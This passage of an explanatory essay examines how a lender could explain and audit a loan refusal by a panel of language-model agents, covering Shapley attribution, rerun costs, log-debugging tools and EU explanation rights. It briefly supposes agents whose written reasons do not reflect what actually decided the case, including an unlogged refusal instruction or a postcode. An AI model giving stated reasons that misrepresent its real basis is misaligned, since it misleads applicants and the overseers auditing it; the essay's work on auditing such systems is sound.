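where the sum runs over every set S of the other arguments, |S| is the number of arguments in the set, and v(S) is the number of refusals when the agents read only the arguments in S.

Two arguments can be added in only two orders. If the income argument comes first, refusals rise from 9 to 18, a gain of 9. If it comes second, they rise from 18 to 19, a gain of 1. Its Shapley value is the average, 5. The missed-payment argument also has a value of 5, and the two values add up to the full rise from 9 to 19.

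Shapley values are needed when arguments are redundant, but they may not show that redundancy. Another panel might refuse 9 times with neither argument, 14 times with either one alone and 19 times with both. Each argument again has a value of 5, but removing the income argument would now cut refusals from 19 to 14 rather than to 18. The lender should therefore publish the four counts along with the Shapley values.

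The number of model calls rises quickly. Each run has two rounds of discussion among three agents, so it takes six calls. Running seven versions 20 times each takes 7 × 20 × 6 = 840 calls, compared with nine for the original panel, and the software may need more calls to find and replace arguments in new messages. Testing every combination of ten arguments would take 1,024 versions and 122,880 calls.

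Investigators can save money by testing only a sample of the combinations. A survey by Liu and Li (2026), *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, describes ContextCite, a tool that does this for the text in a model's prompt. It removes random groups of passages and fits a simple formula to estimate how much the output depends on each passage. The lender could also audit only the refusals that applicants dispute, along with a random sample of the rest.

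### Tools that look for faults in agents' logs

Developers have a similar problem when agents fail at a task and leave a long log. Of the tools Liu and Li describe, C3 is closest to an audit of the loan panel. It keeps the discussion fixed up to one agent's decision, tries different messages from that agent, and compares the results. CausalFlow replaces a step with a workable alternative and checks whether the task then succeeds. ErrorProbe works backwards from a visible fault to the steps that might have caused it, then tests those steps by running the task. CAR changes events in the log, reruns what follows, and uses Shapley values to detect events that duplicate one another or work only in combination.

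All these methods require restoring the original situation. Liu and Li point out that the text of a log may not be enough for this if an agent has done something irreversible or used an outside service that has since changed. The loan panel's situation is easy to restore if its agents only read a file and write messages. If they also look up a live credit record, the lender has to save the record as it was that day.

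Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, combined reruns with a map of how errors spread. They started from logs in which people or models had marked the errors, and looked for kinds of error that tended to come before others and make them more likely. To test a suspected link, they had a language model rewrite the step containing the earlier error, then continued the run from there. They counted the link as validated if the later error became less common. In one set of logs, correcting formatting errors reduced later failures to keep track of context.

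They then gave the map, along with some links they hadn't validated by rerunning, to models that read logs and listed the errors. They scored the lists out of 100, penalising both missed errors and false alarms. On logs of general assistant tasks, the map raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the main comparison, from 33.5 to 42.1. But the model correctly identified both the type and location of an error only 15.3% of the time on these logs, and 2.0% of the time on logs of software-engineering tasks.

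Those figures measure how well a model finds errors by reading a log without rerunning it. They provide little evidence about the accuracy of reruns, but they give any lender reason for caution if it plans to have a model read the transcript and identify the message that decided the case. Newer models may do better.

In the reruns, language models judged whether each repair had worked and whether the later error had gone. The researchers also kept the agents' tool results fixed, so the reruns could miss errors that spread through those tools. Hou and colleagues ran each accuracy test only once and recommend human review. Their map helps a developer decide what to fix first, but it describes patterns across many logs, so it can't explain why one panel refused the decorator. These tools are also usually given runs that are known to have failed. The lender has no correct answer to check a loan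 refusal against, so it has to measure how often the verdict changes instead.

### Reasons that people can contest

Perhaps the lender doesn't always need to know what caused the decision. A judge's written opinion sets out the facts, the law and how the law applies to the facts. A witness's manner may have swayed the judge more than the opinion shows, but an appeal court can still check whether the evidence supports the facts and whether the judge applied the law correctly. If the reasoning is unsound, the court can overturn the judgment without finding out what the judge was thinking.

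A transcript can be useful in the same way. If the panel refuses the loan because the decorator earned only £900 in one month, she can produce a bank statement showing that she earned more, or argue that the lender's policy is to look at average earnings. The result of a rerun wouldn't let her do either, because it might show that her income mattered but not whether it should have. Wang and Yang's Grounded Debate Protocol, which makes agents cite a fact or guideline for each claim, would help here even if the citations had no effect on the agents' votes.

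For this to work, the lender has to reconsider the refusal if the decorator disproves the stated reasons, and apply the same standard to other applicants. Otherwise she might prove that the £900 figure was wrong, and the panel could simply write a new paragraph about the missed payment. Language models can produce such replacements almost without limit, so an appeal against one reason could achieve nothing.

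Contesting the stated reasons also won't reveal a cause that nobody mentioned. Suppose the panel refused because of the unlogged instruction to prefer refusal, or because of the decorator's postcode. Her income really is uneven, so she might lose an appeal about income and never learn what decided the case. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people who can't see how a decision was made can't detect errors or discrimination. It wants explanations that people can act on, with a means of redress.

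The decorator may also ask a more practical question: what would have changed the result? To answer it, the lender should change her file instead of the agents' messages. In another invented test, it runs the whole panel from scratch 20 times on each of three files. The panel refuses her real file 16 times. It refuses 3 times when the file shows steady earnings of £2,600 a month, and 15 times when it shows her real earnings but no missed payment. At nine calls a run, the test takes 540 calls.

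Her unstable income could be the main reason for the refusal even though A's argument about it wasn't decisive, because every agent can read the monthly figures in the file, whether or not anyone mentions them. An investigator who edited only the messages might wrongly tell her that her income hadn't mattered. The lender could test the agents' instructions in the same way, to see whether a more neutral prompt would have led to an approval.

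This still wouldn't guarantee her a loan next year. The lender may have a new model by then, and steady earnings are only one way her file could change. But it would give her a better basis for deciding what to do than the transcript could.

### What EU law requires

Suppose the decorator's lender were in the EU. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to information about decisions that computers make about them without human involvement. The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted that right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case much like hers. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her it had given certain data about her equal weight. The information it gave her suggested her credit was very good.

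The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, and had to show her which of her data the firm had used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. The firm also had to explain any difference between its actual assessment and the one it had described to her.

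The Court also ruled that a company can't withhold an explanation just by calling its methods a trade secret. It has to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. A lender that wanted to keep its agents' instructions secret would presumably face the same procedure.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation that can also apply when a person makes the final decision. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the wording quoted in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*.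 Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* shows that the article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right. The GDPR would therefore probably cover a fully automated refusal.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a law that entered into force a few days earlier, postponed many duties for high-risk systems. For systems used in credit assessment, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. But the amended text on EUR-Lex postpones only parts of the Act's Chapter III, and the European Commission's *Article 86* places the right to an explanation in Chapter IX. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also still lists August 2026 as the general start date.

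However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the main rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are among those postponed until December 2027, so it is unclear how far someone like the decorator could rely on Article 86 before then.

A transcript alone probably wouldn't satisfy either law. It is long and resembles the step-by-step description that the Court found inadequate. It may also omit the decision rule and the agents' instructions, which are part of the procedure actually applied. And if C changed its vote because two peers outnumbered it, its paragraph about income doesn't describe the principle it applied. But the Court hasn't ruled on a panel of language models, and it might accept a clear account of how the system works without requiring the lender to test each argument.

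A short letter could explain the decision better. In it, the lender could tell the decorator that three copies of one model had read her file, that two had refused at first and the third had joined them, and that refusal required all three. The lender could list the information the agents had used, summarise their instructions, and report that in tests the panel usually refused her real file but seldom refused the same file when it showed steady earnings. The lender could attach the transcript so that she could check the figures the agents had cited.
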